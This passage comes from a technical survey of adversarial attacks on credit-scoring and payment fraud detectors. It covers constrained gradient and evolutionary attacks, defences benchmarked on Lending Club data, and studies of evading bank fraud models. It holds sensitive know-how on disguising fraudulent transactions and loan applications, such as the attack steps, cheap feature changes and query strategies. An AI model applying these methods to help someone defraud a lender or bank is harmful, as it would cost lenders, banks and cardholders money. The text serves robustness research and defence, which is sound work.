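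The team's attacks respect four kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | Example | How the attack respects it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | the loan amount lies between the smallest and largest in the training data | it moves values outside the range back to the limit |
| Type | the number of accounts is a whole number, and the term is 36 or 60 months | it rounds to a valid value |
| Immutability | the applicant cannot change a grade that the lender assigns | it leaves the field alone |
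| Relation | the instalment follows from amount, rate and term | it uses a penalty and a repair step |

Simonetto and colleagues treat 19 features as immutable because Lending Club controls them. They list ten relations, seven of which are non-linear, such as the instalment formula, which raises a term containing the rate to a power. The paper gives the total as 28 features in one place and 47, after one-hot encoding, in another, so the attacker can change either 9 or 28 features, depending on which total includes the 19.

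Lending Club had approved every loan in the data, including the charged-off loans that the paper calls "rejected loans". The data exclude the applicants Lending Club rejected. Those applicants probably included many of the riskiest borrowers, so the results may not hold for them.

### Turning a rule into a penalty

Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD) is a version of projected gradient descent that takes these rules into account. It maximises the model's loss L minus a penalty for every broken rule:

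L − Σ penalty

A penalty is zero if the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, an earlier study with a similar title, list how to translate each type of rule:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a = b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| both rule A and rule B | the sum of the two penalties |
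| either rule A or rule B | the smaller of the two penalties |

One rule for the Lending Club data requires a term of 36 or 60 months and no more open accounts than accounts in total. Its penalty is

min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open − total)

An applicant with a 36-month loan and 5 open accounts out of 11 has a penalty of zero. If the attack tries a 40-month term and 13 open accounts, the penalty is 4 + 2 = 6. The gradient of this penalty pushes the term back towards 36 and the number of open accounts towards 11.

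Penalties work less well for equations, because gradient steps get close to equality but rarely reach it exactly. For the loan of 10,500 with the old instalment, the penalty is |332.14 − 348.75| = 16.61. The attack could reduce this penalty by raising the instalment, but it could also do so by lowering the loan again, which would undo the change. The repair step instead recalculates the instalment as 348.75 and leaves the loan amount unchanged.

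The whole attack on one record runs as follows:

1. Start from the original record. A second run starts from a random point within the budget, in case the first gets stuck among invalid records.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss minus the penalties, take a step in that direction, and move the result back within the budget if necessary.
3. Combine three-quarters of this step with one-quarter of the previous change. This momentum keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly.
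4. Repair the equations.
5. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps improved the result or if the search has stalled.
6. After ten rounds, take the best record and check that it obeys every rule, stays within the budget and gets a different label from the model.

The budget limits the Euclidean distance between the original and altered records, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Simonetto and colleagues set the limit at 0.5. Unlike a limit on the largest single change, this limit applies to all the fields together, so an attacker who changes one field by 0.4 can change a second by at most 0.3.

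### Evolutionary search and the combined attack

The Multi-Objective Evolutionary Adversarial Attack (MOEVA) needs no gradients. It keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them to produce new ones, and selects the best for the next generation. Selection favors records for which the model assigns a low probability to the correct class, the distance from the original is small, and the total penalty is low.

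Suppose one candidate obeys every rule and fools the model, but its distance of 0.6 exceeds the budget. Another fools the model within the budget but has the wrong instalment. A method that required candidates to meet all three conditions from the start would discard both. MOEVA can keep them, and combining them may produce a candidate that meets all three.

MOEVA creates 100 new records in each of 100 generations, so it queries the model about 10,000 times per borrower. A lender can easily run that many queries on its own model, but an ordinary applicant could not, so MOEVA's success rate doesn't measure the threat from applicants.

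The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first because gradient steps take little computation, then runs MOEVA only on the borrowers for whom CAPGD found no valid adversarial example. CAA therefore finishes quickly on a weak model but takes nearly as long as a full MOEVA search on a robust one.

### Results for five credit-scoring networks

In the NeurIPS 2024 version of their paper, Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA with white-box access on five networks. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, the mechanism behind large language models, to select which fields to combine or emphasise. RLN learns how strongly to limit the size of each weight, STG learns gates that switch fields on or off, and VIME first trains by filling in hidden values.

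The attacks on transaction models described earlier counted changed predictions in both directions. Here, the team attacked only charged-off loans that the network had correctly flagged, so every successful attack changes the prediction in the direction a dishonest borrower would want. The published accuracy is therefore the network's recall, the share of charged-off loans it catches.

| Network | Caught before attack | After CAPGD | After MOEVA | After CAA | Time for MOEVA | Time for CAA |
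|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 124 s | 83 s |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 50 s | 10 s |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 49 s | 13 s |
| STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 60 s | 57 s |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 68 s | 23 s |

CAPGD alone took one to five seconds. On VIME, it nearly matched the combined attack, but on TabTransformer it missed many successful attacks that the slower search then found. Running CAPGD first made the whole attack five times faster on RLN. It saved less time on STG, where most borrowers still had to go through the search.

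The results are alarming for four of the networks, but these networks were poor at identifying bad borrowers even without an attack. According to the precision and recall figures in a later benchmark by the same researchers, they flag 41% to 45% of all loans, and about two-thirds of the flagged borrowers repaid. Many of the borrowers the attack disguised were probably close to the cut-off, where a small change is enough to reverse the decision. A model that separated good and bad borrowers more clearly might be harder to fool.

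STG kept most of its recall without any defence. Poor gradients are an unlikely explanation, since MOEVA does not use them, and a third attack that also searches without gradients still left STG with a recall of 53.0%. One possible reason is that STG's gates favour fields that the applicant cannot change. A list of the selected fields would be the simplest way to check, but the published results do not include one.

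### A failed attack may only be a weak attack

A weak attack can make a vulnerable model look robust. CPGD, the predecessor of CAPGD, already used penalties, but it had no effect on any of the five networks in the 2024 tests. A lender who used only CPGD would have judged all five robust, yet CAPGD reduced the recall of three of them to below 7%.

But in 2023, Simonetto and colleagues reported that CPGD lowered RLN's recall from 68.1% to 1.9% and VIME's from 66.6% to 13.7%. Both papers give the same schedule of step sizes, but the 2023 formula rescales every gradient to a length of 1. The 2024 formula uses the gradient as it is, so steps can become very small where the gradient is small. This may explain the difference in results, and it means that CAPGD's large advantage over CPGD in the 2024 paper partly depends on how the team implemented CPGD.

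The repair step also mattered most for loans. Simonetto and colleagues removed the parts of CAPGD one at a time. Without repair after each round, TabNet caught 30.4% of bad loans, compared with 6.3% under the full attack. For VIME, the figures were 17.9% and 2.6%. Removing the repair made practically no difference on the other three datasets, which cover phishing, computer networks and intensive care. A lender that borrows an attack from another field could therefore leave out the repair step it needs.

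Larger budgets revealed another weakness of the attack. The next table gives the share of bad loans that each network still caught under CAA.

| Network | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1 | Budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 23.8% | 7.9% | 2.2% | 7.1% |
| RLN | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| VIME | 17.0% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| STG | 59.5% | 53.6% | 38.5% | 48.9% |
| TabNet | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

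Three networks seem to recover noticeably when the budget rises from 1 to 5. A perfect attack could not produce this result, because every change allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so the search must have got worse. Simonetto and colleagues explain that, with large budgets, inconsistencies between the range limits and the relations can lead the attack to invalid records. An evaluator should therefore keep successful records from smaller budgets when testing larger ones, so that the measured recall cannot rise as the budget grows.

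### Seven defences in one benchmark

The same researchers then compared defences on a larger scale in *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), testing more than 200 models on five tasks: credit scoring, predicting deaths in intensive care, and detecting phishing, malware and botnets. Their benchmark, TabularBench, uses CAA as the standard attack and includes a public leaderboard and ready-trained models.

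The seven defences are adversarial training and six ways of adding artificial records to the training data:

- WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN train one network to produce records and another to tell them from real ones, until the first becomes good at imitation.
- TVAE learns to compress records into a few numbers and rebuild them, then produces new records from random compressed values.
- GOGGLE learns which fields depend on one another and uses that structure to produce new records.
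- Cutmix takes two real records of the same class and combines half the fields of one with half the fields of the other.

Each training batch contained as many artificial records as real ones. Cutmix is the crudest of the six methods and can easily break loan arithmetic, for example by combining one borrower's loan amount with another's instalment. But it was the best choice more often than any other method, in 7 of 20 combinations of network and task.

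TabularBench includes 70 credit-scoring models. The table gives the share of bad loans they still detected under attack. The ranges cover the six kinds of artificial data.

| Network | No defence | Artificial data only | Adversarial training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9% | 4.8–10.1% | 70.3% | 56.4–78.5% |
| RLN | 0.0% | 0.0–0.5% | 63.0% | 32.0–64.3% |
| VIME | 2.4% | 0.5–2.0% | 10.4% | 52.9–76.8% |
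| STG | 53.6% | 22.2–59.5% | 12.1% | 36.2–81.2% |
| TabNet | 0.4% | 0.0–2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0–100% |

Artificial data without adversarial training was almost useless here. Adversarial training worked very well for TabTransformer and RLN, but it left VIME vulnerable and seemed to ruin STG and TabNet. Combining the two fixed these problems for VIME and STG, but five of the six kinds of artificial data made RLN do worse than it did with adversarial training alone.

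These results revise the team's 2023 conclusion that adversarial training is sufficient even with adversarial examples that break the constraints, which take much less computation to produce. The conclusion holds for TabTransformer and RLN on the Lending Club data. VIME was already an exception in 2023, when it caught only 14.7% of bad loans after training with examples that broke the constraints.

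### Comparing models that refuse equally many loans

TabNet's robustness scores range from 0% to 100% because the models at both extremes don't distinguish between borrowers. With adversarial training and GOGGLE data, TabNet flags every loan. No attack can then get a borrower approved, so the model scores 100%, but a lender using it would make no loans. Most of the other TabNet models approve everyone and score 0%.

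Models that still work can also improve their scores under attack by flagging more borrowers, good and bad alike. The highest score apart from TabNet's is 81.2%, for STG with adversarial training and CTGAN data. This model's recall and precision imply that it flags about 63% of all loans, compared with 42% for the undefended STG.

Adversarial training alone had the opposite effect on STG, reducing its recall before any attack from 66.4% to 15.6%. Simonetto and colleagues describe this as a significant loss of performance, but ROC AUC fell only from 0.709 to 0.679, so the model still ranked borrowers nearly as well as before. Its scores had shifted relative to the cut-off, and a lender could recover much of the lost recall by setting a new cut-off.

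A fairer comparison uses models that flag a similar share of loans. This is possible for four networks, which still flagged close to their original share after adversarial training with TVAE data. The flagged shares below are calculated from the published precision, recall and default rate.

| Network and training | ROC AUC | Loans flagged | Bad loans caught before attack | Bad loans caught under attack |
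|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, ordinary | 0.717 | 45% | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| TabTransformer, defended | 0.702 | 46% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| RLN, ordinary | 0.719 | 43% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| RLN, defended | 0.708 | 44% | 67.0% | 64.3% |
| VIME, ordinary | 0.714 | 42% | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| VIME, defended | 0.705 | 45% | 67.8% | 66.1% |
| STG, ordinary | 0.709 | 42% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| STG, defended | 0.706 | 45% | 68.9% | 67.8% |

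The defence prevents nearly all the damage within this budget and lowers ROC AUC by between 0.003 and 0.015. A large lender would have to work out how many extra defaults that loss means, but it seems a small loss to accept for a model that applicants might try to manipulate. TVAE stands out here partly because its models are easy to compare, so a lender should test the methods on its own data before choosing one, setting the cut-off so that the refusal rate is the same for each.

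### Does performance on clean data predict robustness?

For ordinary networks, performance before an attack does not predict performance under attack. The five undefended networks all catch between 66% and 70% of bad loans before an attack, but between 0% and 54% under attack. Across the credit models with standard training, Simonetto and colleagues report a correlation of 0.15 between the two figures, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. After adversarial training the correlation is 0.76, and they conclude that the two are then related.

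The higher correlation, 0.76, is less informative than it looks, because recall under attack cannot exceed recall before it. A model that catches few bad loans to begin with must therefore score low on both. The benchmark's published results reproduce the 0.76 once the six TabNet models that give every borrower the same label are excluded. Two of the remaining 29 models caught fewer than a fifth of bad loans before the attack, and without them the correlation falls to about 0.56.

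A lender choosing between two versions of VIME by their results on clean data would have picked the one more vulnerable to attack. With adversarial training alone, VIME had a clean ROC AUC of 0.713 and caught 10.4% of bad loans under attack. With TVAE data added, its clean ROC AUC was slightly lower, at 0.705, but it caught 66.1% of bad loans under attack.

Testing with an attack that ignores the constraints is no substitute either. On the Lending Club data, such an attack left every network's recall practically unchanged, because TabularBench counts an invalid record as a failed attack. The undefended RLN would therefore look perfectly robust, although CAA disguised every bad loan that the network had caught. Counting invalid records as successful attacks would instead understate the networks' robustness.

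### What a distance of 0.5 leaves out

The distance between two rescaled records doesn't measure how hard it is for an applicant to change one into the other. A lender might rescale each field so that the smallest value in its data becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. If incomes range from 0 to 1,000,000, a change of 0.5 lets an applicant claim an extra 500,000. If one customer with an income of 10 million joins the data, the same change allows an extra 5 million, although nothing about the applicant is different. The lender could disprove either claim by asking for a payslip.

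Categorical features have the opposite problem, because an easy change can cover a large distance. In a one-hot block of zeros and ones, switching from one loan purpose to another changes two columns by 1 each, a distance of 1.41. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 could not make that switch, although a borrower can tick a different box at no cost. The published TabularBench results all use this Euclidean distance, although the software supports others. The benchmark's designers point out that nobody has tested the alternatives against human judgement. Limiting attacks by their cost in money would test something different.

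The method also assumes that changing the application leaves the borrower's true risk unchanged. This is reasonable for a false statement, since claiming a higher income does not make anyone better able to repay. But a borrower who actually asks for 8,000 instead of 10,000 on the same terms pays 265.71 a month instead of 332.14, and may be less likely to default. The model may then be right to approve the loan. The published success rates do not separate false statements from real changes to the loan, so some of the successes may be harmless.

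The results also depend on the list of rules, which people write by hand. If a rule is missing, the attack can produce impossible loans and seem stronger than it is. The attack also misses records that a real borrower could submit if a rule is too strict. The number of rules for Lending Club is itself uncertain, since the TabularBench paper gives nine relations in one table and ten in its appendix. The range limits are loose because they come from the most extreme values in the training data. A record can satisfy every rule and still look odd to a loan officer. A filter that checks the same rules catches attacks that ignore them, but it lets every successful CAA record through because those records satisfy the rules by design.

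The last assumption that favors the attacker is white-box access. Simonetto and colleagues described ten kinds of attacker in 2023, with five levels of access to the model and its data, each with or without knowledge of the constraints. An attacker with the least access resembles someone who trains a substitute on a public credit dataset from another lender. Among the adversarially trained networks, TabTransformer was the hardest to fool through a substitute and VIME the easiest. No network was consistently the best substitute, so an outsider would have to guess which one to train, as in the tournament on transaction models.

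### Boosted trees are still the main gap

Many lenders would use boosted trees for this task, with some justification. In TabularBench, XGBoost has a ROC AUC of 0.723 on the Lending Club data, barely above all five networks. The benchmark reports XGBoost's performance only on clean data. The NeurIPS paper reports tests of such models only in an appendix, and the CAPGD half of the attack cannot work on them directly because it needs gradients.

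The networks' results differ too much from one another to be a good guide to how XGBoost would perform under attack. The defences do not carry over easily either, since the usual form of adversarial training also relies on gradients. Zeng and colleagues have since begun to test XGBoost itself, using query-only attacks. A lender can also run MOEVA on its own trees, because the search uses only their scores. At about 10,000 scores per borrower, a test on 1,000 charged-off loans would take about ten million predictions, which is practical for a model that scores a table row in a fraction of a millisecond.

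## Payment fraud detectors whose inputs are computed from past transactions

Payment records depend on other payments as well as on formulas linking their own fields, which are the constraint on loan records, because fraud detectors rarely score the raw payment alone. The bank receives the amount, time, merchant and card number, then computes features such as the number of payments the card has made in the last day. A thief with a stolen card can choose some of the raw fields but cannot directly set the computed ones.

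### One changed payment, several changed features

In this invented example, a thief steals a card on Tuesday morning and makes the last three payments. The count and the sum cover the 24 hours up to and including each payment.

| Payment | Time | Amount | Count | Sum | Sum if payment 3 is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:00 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | Monday 18:00 | 40 | 2 | 60 | 60 |
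| 3 | Tuesday 10:00 | 300 | 2 | 340 | 140 |
| 4 | Tuesday 15:00 | 60 | 3 | 400 | 200 |
| 5 | Tuesday 20:00 | 30 | 3 | 390 | 190 |

If the thief spends 100 instead of 300 in the third payment, the sum falls for that payment and for both later ones. Features derived from the sum also change. The average payment in the window of payment 5 drops from 130 to 63, so payment 5, at 30, goes from less than a quarter of the average to nearly half. Changing the timing also changes features. Delaying the third payment until 21:00 would lower the count for payments 4 and 5 from three to two and raise its own count from two to three.

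An attack that changes the computed features directly can easily produce a combination of values that no real payment could have. For example, it might set the count for payment 4 to 1 but leave the sum at 400. If payment 4 were the card's only payment that day, the sum would have to equal its amount, which is 60. The repair step for loans recalculated an instalment from other fields in the same row, but the bank would need the card's other payments to recalculate these features.

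Carminati, Santini and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), examined what such an attack could achieve if an insider wrote the computed features directly into the bank's system. Of their three gradient attacks on a neural network, two fooled it on at least 98% of frauds and the third on 12%. Only 16% of the altered frauds from those two attacks, and 9% from the third, also fooled a random forest, a model in which many separately trained decision trees vote. The attacks also needed large changes to the features. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) similarly computes gradient-sign steps on a logistic regression and tests them on a random forest trained on the same data.

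### Working forward from the raw payment

Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, avoid impossible records by starting from the raw payment. The team, mostly from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, changes the fields a fraudster controls and then works out what the bank's system would have computed. The procedure has four steps:

1. Replace fields such as the location or card issuer with values that occur in the data, changing linked fields together.
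2. Shift the time of the payment and update the features that depend on it.
3. Change the amount and update the sums, averages and ratios.
4. If the fraudster has moved to another card, reset the card's history, so that its count of payments starts again at 1.

When a payment's amount changes, the sum is easy to update because it changes by the same amount. A change in the payment's time is harder to account for, because different payments then fall inside the windows. Recomputing every window during training would take too long, so Melo and colleagues estimated the results. For a busy merchant, they looked up the feature's average value in the hour to which the payment moved, since one payment hardly affects the total. For a card with few payments, they used a regression model to predict the new values from the old ones and the length of the delay. They dropped the features they could not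 estimate well and found no significant loss of performance.

The data came from a payment network and included about 34 million online card payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. That rate is higher than the network's overall fraud rate because the sample contained every card with a fraud but only 5% of the others. Specialists had designed about 250 of the computed features for a production system. The model was LightGBM, an implementation of gradient-boosted trees, and it caught 58% of frauds at a threshold that flagged 1% of legitimate payments.

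The simulated attacker sees the model's scores but not its parameters. A budget from 0 to 100 limits the changes, and each kind of change uses up an amount based on interviews with fraud experts. Even a random search with 500 rounds disguised between about 20% and 80% of the frauds, depending on the budget. A greedy search did better at nearly every budget.

Switching to another card was one of the most effective changes. This may not count as evading the model, since a payment from a freshly stolen card is arguably a new fraud rather than a disguised old one. The success rates at large budgets therefore partly reflect how little information a detector has about a card's first fraudulent payment.

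### Adversarial training without gradients

Because the search needs only scores, Melo and colleagues could also use it for adversarial training of boosted trees. In each round, they attack some of the frauds in the training set (5% in the main experiments) and replace the originals with the altered versions, still labelled as fraud. They then continue boosting, attack every fraud in the validation set, and repeat until performance stops improving.

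Melo and colleagues measured performance with a partial ROC AUC, which covers only false-positive rates of up to 1% and is rescaled so that a perfect model scores 1. The original model scored 0.42. Moderate attacks reduced the undefended model's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones left it no better than guessing. They report that adversarial training prevents these large drops, but the defended models lost between 4% and 7% of their performance on unaltered payments. A 7% loss would lower a score of 0.42 to about 0.39.

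The 30% is the undefended model's loss, and the defended models did not necessarily recover all of it. During tuning, with a budget of 30, the best configuration lost only about 1% on unaltered payments, but every defended model lost at least 4% on the later payments reserved for testing. A bank that judged the defence by its tuning results might therefore underestimate this loss.

A model trained against attacks with a budget of 30, which rules out changing cards, resisted small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets. A bank would therefore need some idea of which attacks to expect before choosing a training budget.

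The procedure updates the features of the attacked payment but not those of later payments on the same card. In the example above, it would correct the sum for payment 3 but leave the old sums for payments 4 and 5, so this kind of test would understate the gain to a thief who lowered all three amounts. The estimated features could also make some attacks look stronger or weaker than they would be in a real system.

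### Image attacks and the wrong cut-off

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony (2021), by contrast, adapted existing image attacks to fraud data in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*. They applied three attacks from a public software library to an XGBoost model, and at first every attempt failed.

The cause was the library's cut-off, which counted a record as rejected only if its score exceeded 0.5. That is reasonable when the two classes are equally common, but fraud is rare, so fraud models often use a much lower cut-off. This one rejected everything above 0.192. For example, the model rejected a record that scored 0.275, but the attack software treated it as already accepted and left it unchanged. Once the team supplied the correct cut-off, all three attacks succeeded on every record.

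One of the attacks, called ZOO, also needed a new loss function. ZOO estimates gradients by comparing the scores of slightly different records. For a fraud score p, its original loss was

max(log p − log(1 − p), 0)

This is zero for every score of 0.5 or less, so the search gains nothing by lowering the score further. Cartella and colleagues replaced it with

max(p − τ, 0)

where τ is the model's cut-off. The record with a score of 0.275 now has a loss of 0.083, which the search can reduce. In the published example, changing one field, the status of the applicant's checking account, lowered the score to 0.127.

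A faulty attack had made a vulnerable model look robust, as happened with CPGD on the loan data. Zeng and colleagues examine this kind of test design error in their benchmark. The attacks had no fixed limit on how far they could change a record, so the 100% success rate after the correction is less informative than it looks. The Boundary attack, for example, starts from a record that the model accepts and moves it closer to the original.

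The number of changed fields is more useful. Cartella and colleagues assumed that a human investigator would check 10 of the 20 fields, and they gave changes to those fields more weight in the distance that the attack minimises. The Boundary attack then changed 214 checked fields instead of 592. When they also froze the fields that an applicant cannot alter, the total was 228, or about three for each of the 82 records. For ZOO, the two steps together only reduced the total from 159 to 153.

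These detailed results come from 1,000 German loan applications, with rejected applications treated as frauds. They show how to adapt an attack to an unusual cut-off, but the records contain no features computed from a series of payments. *Evolutionary Adversarial Attacks on Payment Systems* (2021) uses two large public card-fraud datasets and compares several black-box attacks, including the three that Sony adapted. The paper's evolutionary search needed far fewer queries than the other attacks and could reuse information from earlier successes. Query counts matter because a fraudster without a substitute model has to send a real payment for each query.

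### Attackers who have taken over an account

An attacker with access to a victim's online bank account can see earlier transfers and estimate the features computed from them. *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) used data from one of the largest Italian banks to test attacks that imitate a customer's habits. In their 2020 study, Carminati and colleagues also gave the attacker a substitute model to screen each planned transfer. Paladini and colleagues, from the same university, later extended this approach to poisoning the detector through retraining.

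The 2020 study used real transfers from one bank, recorded in 2012–13 and 2014–15. The data contained no frauds, so the team created artificial ones with help from experts. The black-box attacker had the older dataset and one month of each victim's transfers, but did not know which model or features the bank used. The ranges in the table cover three attack plans, from 20 transfers of €2,500 per victim to five of €15,000.

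| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Attack transfers missed | Victims with at least one transfer flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Active learning | 10% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| BankSealer | 89% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

The active-learning detector combines a neural network that detects anomalies with a random forest trained on analysts' feedback. BankSealer, the system the bank actually used, missed 89% of the artificial frauds even without any attempt at evasion, according to a calculation from the published recall figures, so there is little sign that the attack had any effect on it. The team kept the bank's own settings for BankSealer but tuned the other detectors on the artificial frauds. The random forest missed far more frauds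 under attack, although it was still one of the hardest detectors to evade.

Getting one transfer past the detector is also much easier than completing the whole plan. With 20 small transfers planned, the substitute model let through about 12 per victim, and the random forest missed 63% of those. If each transfer had an independent 63% chance of passing, all 12 would pass for only about 0.4% of victims. The forest actually flagged nothing for 7% of victims, so its misses seem to have clustered on certain customers. Carminati and colleagues conclude that the high risk of detection would make the method unattractive to a real criminal if the bank uses a random forest.

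An attacker who knew how the bank computed its features got 52% to 65% of transfers past the random forest, about the same as one who did not. An attacker with complete knowledge checked each transfer on an exact copy of the detector before submitting it, so every submitted transfer passed. A more informative measure is the share of planned transfers that the copy accepted, which was 31% to 39% for the random forest, 57% to 73% for XGBoost and 68% to 78% for the neural network. The random forest was therefore harder to evade even for a fully informed attacker, but this robustness did not extend to boosted trees.

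### Thieves who have only the card

Most card thieves have no access to the cardholder's account. *FRAUD-RLA* simulates a thief who has no training data and knows neither the card's history nor how the detector works. The attack uses a reinforcement learning program, which proposes values for the fields the thief controls and learns from a reward of 1 if the payment passes and 0 if the bank blocks it.

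The researchers trained two detectors on artificial card payments and paired each with a rule that rejected extreme values. Without an attack, the random forest missed 18% of frauds and the neural network 19%. The table shows the average share of attack payments that passed in the first 4,000 attempts.

| Features the thief can choose | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75% | 89% |
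| All except the payment terminal's history | 53% | 91% |
| All except the customer's history | 74% | 92% |
| Only the payment's own fields | 28% | 97% |

Computed features protected the random forest well when the thief could influence neither transaction history. They did not protect the neural network, and the attack's success rate rose, possibly because the attacking program had fewer values to learn. A bank therefore cannot assume that a detector is safe just because the thief cannot influence most of its inputs.

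The forest was less well protected on a public dataset of real card payments, where between 64% and 69% of the payments still passed when the thief controlled only a quarter of the features. The features in that dataset are anonymised, so the researchers had to choose at random which ones the thief could control. They also used equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments in all their datasets, so their detectors differ from those that banks train on data in which fraud is rare.

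At a success rate of 28%, about 2,900 of the 4,000 attempts would fail, which is a lot for a thief whose card is blocked after each failure. The simulation also treats every attempt as independent, whereas repeated attempts at the same terminal would change the terminal's history and could make later payments look more suspicious. The detector also does not learn from the frauds it has blocked. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) identifies this as a general weakness of the field, since most attacks target static systems while many real applications process a continuous stream of data.

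### What is known about attacks on real systems

Cartella and colleagues also tested their method on a fraud detector in commercial use. They prepared 44 altered frauds using a substitute model and submitted them to the live system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original and accepted six (14%) without a human check. With so few cases, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 6% and 27%. The researchers kept the system's details confidential and did not report how it had treated the originals of those six, so some might have been accepted without the changes.

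This was a controlled test, but there is good evidence that criminals adapt, including the real attacks used to test GAMER. Melo and colleagues also list changes of amount, time and card among the common tactics of card fraudsters. But criminals can adapt to a detector without using a model to compute adversarial examples. *FRAUD-RLA* cites earlier research suggesting that most fraudsters do not consider the cardholder's habits before their first payment with a stolen card, although they would have to in order to control the features computed from the card's history.

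None of these studies documents a criminal who computed an adversarial example against a bank's model. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a missed fraud looks like an ordinary payment, and the bank can't tell from its records whether the thief calculated the amount, guessed it or learned it from earlier refusals. A run of slightly different declined payments followed by one that passes would be stronger evidence, and a bank could search its logs for such runs. But a person could also produce one by lowering the amount after each refusal, which is a crude, manual query attack. The bank has reason to test its detector against that kind of search whether or not the thief uses software.

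## Attacks measured by what they cost and earn

A thief who keeps lowering a payment until the bank accepts it gives up some profit each time. Most robustness tests ignore this loss because they limit the distance between the original and altered records. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) limit the attacker's spending instead.

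Distance and price can be far apart. By their estimate, a fraudster with the right software can change the device type in a card payment for ten cents, although the switch is a large one in the rescaled data. Improving a credit score costs far more. Kireev and colleagues assume that a borrower pays $10,000 to share the credit of somebody with a perfect score, which halves the gap between the borrower's own score and the maximum of 1. Raising a score from x to x' then costs

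10,000 · log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x'))

A rise from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, the same as a rise from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first is five times as large. Either rise costs as much as 100,000 changes of device type.

### A fixed budget or a minimum profit

Kireev and colleagues define two attackers. Both start from a record x with the correct label y and look for a feasible record x' that the model F labels wrongly. The cost-bounded attacker has a fixed sum ε to spend on each record:

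F(x') ≠ y and c(x, x') ≤ ε

Here c(x, x') is the total price of the changes. The utility-bounded attacker also considers the gain g(x') from a successful attack, and acts only if the profit reaches a minimum τ:

F(x') ≠ y and g(x') − c(x, x') ≥ τ

If the changes do not affect the gain, the second condition becomes c(x, x') ≤ g(x) − τ. The attacker then has a separate budget for each record and will spend more on the valuable ones.

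Suppose that every change costs 30 and that a fraudster is considering three payments:

| Payment | Worth | Changes needed | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 3 | 90 | 410 |
| B | 80 | 3 | 90 | −10 |
| C | 80 | 1 | 30 | 50 |

A cost-bounded attacker with 100 to spend on each payment would disguise all three, and one with 60 would disguise only C. Neither has a reason to prefer A to B, because both payments cost the same to disguise. A utility-bounded attacker with τ = 0 would disguise A and C but not B. C is the cheapest to disguise, but A is by far the most profitable. A bank that trained its model only against attacks costing up to 60 would leave itself unprotected against its most expensive fraud.

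### Finding a cheap disguise

The search is greedy, like most of the strong attacks in the tournament, but it takes prices into account. At each step, it makes the single change that buys the largest increase in the desired score per dollar:

(new score − old score) / price of the change

For example, a detector might give a fraudulent payment a 30% probability of being legitimate. Changing the email domain costs $0.20 and raises this to 34%, or 20 percentage points per dollar. Using a different card instead costs $20 and raises it from 30% to 60%, or 1.5 points per dollar. The search therefore changes the email domain first, and continues until the model changes its label or no affordable change is left.

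This greedy method can miss the cheapest attack, so Kireev and colleagues compared it with a slower search that always finds it. The greedy attacks cost 1.8 times the minimum on average, although at least half cost only the minimum. A few cost over 100 times as much, presumably because they included a $20 card when a change costing a few cents would have been enough.

The search also works on boosted trees, but the cost function leaves out the failed payments a fraudster would make without a substitute model to test attacks on.

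### Card payments and loan applications

The card dataset, IEEE-CIS, has about 600,000 transactions, and the attacker can change three fields. The loan dataset, from Home Credit, has about 300,000 applicants, and the attacker can change 28 of the 33 fields. Kireev and colleagues based some prices on illegal online marketplaces and chose others for illustration.

| Change | Assumed price |
|---|---|
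| Device type, card payment | $0.10 |
| Email domain, card payment | $0.20 |
| Card type | $20 |
| Weekday or hour of the loan application | $0.10 |
| Declared income | $1 per extra dollar |
| Phone details | $10 |
| Car ownership, housing or occupation | $100 |
| Education or family status | $1,000 |
| Outside credit score | $10,000 per halving of the gap |

On the card data, attacks with a $10 budget fooled logistic regression, XGBoost and TabNet on an average of 45% of the records they had classified correctly. That budget does not cover a new card, so these attacks cost at most 30 cents. With a $30 budget, the success rate was 57%. The published rate for an unlimited budget is 68%, which is hard to explain because changing all three fields costs only $20.30, which the $30 budget already covers. Broader versions of the search reached 56% to 57% with no budget limit.

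TabNet was especially vulnerable, with nearly every record convertible into a successful attack at an average profit of $125. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was only 62% accurate even without an attack. The profits count the full transaction amount as the gain, so a thief who has to resell stolen goods at a discount would earn less.

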